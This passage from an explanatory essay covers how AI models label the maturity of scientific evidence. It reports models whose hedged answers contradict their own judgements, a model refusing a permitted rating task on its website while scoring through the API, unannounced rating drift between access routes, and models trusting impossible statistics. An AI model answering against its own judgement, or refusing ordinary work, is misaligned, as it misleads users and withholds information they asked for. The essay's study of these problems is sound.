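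The problem doesn't seem to be going away as models improve. Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers, and the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their answers (a correlation of 0.81 with a public index of capability). The models were much plainer about questions that had been studied. When given a paper that answered the question, they said it had been studied in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

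Zyskind's remedy is to get the model's judgement first and then put it into a fixed template, which states the yes-or-no verdict and explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%, though a template that opens with the verdict almost guarantees such a gain. Telling the models to begin with their judgement did much less, raising the average across the six systems from 52% to 63%, because they went on to describe earlier work in a way that took the verdict back. The same approach could work for maturity if the label is chosen in a separate step and the prose has to keep to it.

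### The same claim, a different verdict

Even a clear verdict may depend on whether the user asks on a company's website or through its *API*, the connection that programmers use. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested four model families (Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini) on an ethnonationalist, pseudo-scientific statement. It starts from accepted ideas about how evolution favours helping relatives, then stretches them to whole populations and treats migration as a threat to their "genetic continuity". The researchers asked the models to rate the statement's reliability from 0 to 100 on current evidence, and repeated the test four times through both routes between October 2025 and February 2026.

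All the models gave 95 to 100 to one control statement, a basic account of natural selection, and 0 to 5 to the other, a discredited theory of inheritance. Most gave the target statement between 15 and 45 when queried through the API in November, while the default versions of Grok Fast gave it 70 to 75.

The changes over time are more troubling than the scores. In late October, Grok 4's website gave ratings from 10 to 92. About two weeks later it gave about 70 nearly every time, though no version change had been announced, while the API score stayed at about 25. In February, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the website. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the website, at 36, than through the API, at 15.

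In the February website result, 13 of the 15 answers were 0 with no explanation. Scarso and colleagues read this as a breakdown, but it could equally be the best result in the study, because the prompt forbade explanations and 0 is a defensible rating for a claim that biologists reject. One run, which answered 40 and then added 0, does look unstable.

They regard refusing to give a score as the most defensible response. Claude Opus 4.1 refused on all 15 website runs but gave a score of 25 every time through the API, and its successors gave scores. A refusal avoids lending the claim credibility, but it also leaves out the useful information that the first part of the statement draws on mainstream biology and the last part has no support. A single number can't express that either, because a 40 might mean the claim is untested, disputed, or half right.

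### What developers write down

Developers try to control some of this through published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists its rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, which means they are defaults that a user can change. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and one version is dated 27 October 2025.

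*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic writes that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process".

The two headings from the Spec show why a rule about tone isn't enough. A model should give one answer when it describes a settled claim objectively, and several when it surveys opinion. Before it can follow either rule, it has to decide whether the question is a matter of fact or opinion, which in science means judging how mature the evidence is.

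### Whose judgement should the label follow?

An expert body is the obvious candidate for a model to follow. Its grades are public and dated, and a body that uses GRADE also gives its reasons, so a critic can find the step that went wrong. A model's own verdict is harder to check. Scarso and colleagues could see that Grok's rating had changed but not why, and a user who asked only once would not have known that it had changed.

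Models can also give weight to statistics without checking whether they are valid. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models conflicting sources and added statistics to the weakest one. Valid statistics made it the dominant source, and mathematically impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. When shown that source alone and asked for a statistical review, the models could often identify the specific flaw. As in Zyskind's experiment, the models had a relevant ability that they didn't use in the main task.

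One argument against deferring to official bodies is that they can be slow to update their conclusions. Cochrane strongly supported probiotics for premature babies in 2014 and did not publish a more cautious update until 2020. A model that followed Cochrane would have repeated the older conclusion for six years, whatever trials came out in between. Most claims have no official grade to follow. Official bodies can also come under political pressure, and a model that deferred to them would have followed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when it changed its page on vaccines and autism.

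Defenders of official grades can fairly reply that the change was public, so people noticed within days and could compare the page with its earlier version and with what other countries' agencies said. If a company adjusted a model's view of vaccines under similar pressure, outsiders might only see that the answers had changed. Following several independent bodies also makes pressure on any single government less effective. These replies don't answer the complaint about delay, since a panel needs time to read the studies properly.

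The best defence of relying on a model's judgement is that its weighing of the evidence can be made open to challenge. A system can list the studies it used, mark which way each one points, record the model version and date, and run the same question many times to see if the verdict holds. Anyone could then dispute the inputs, much as they would with a GRADE table, though the list may not reflect what actually produced the verdict. The model's view also isn't fully independent, because it learned from text that includes the official reports. Agreement between the model and those reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two panels that worked separately.

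A developer could show both judgements with their dates instead of choosing one. An invented entry might read: "Official review, March 2021: low certainty of a small benefit. Model's assessment, December 2026: moderate certainty, because two later trials with 3,100 people found the same benefit." The reader can see that the judgements differ because one is older, and can look up the two trials.

Showing two labels side by side risks creating a false balance of its own. If an expert panel labels a claim settled and a model labels it contested, readers may mistake the model's error for a live dispute. The entry above avoids this because the second judgement includes the evidence that the first one lacked. It seems right to show a second label that departs from a recent official grade only if the model can cite later studies or a specific error in the review.

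Official bodies should also have new evidence when they depart from their own earlier verdicts. Under that rule, a model asked about vaccines and autism would report that the agency changed its page in November 2025 and that no new evidence explained the change. It would still describe the claim that vaccines cause autism as refuted.
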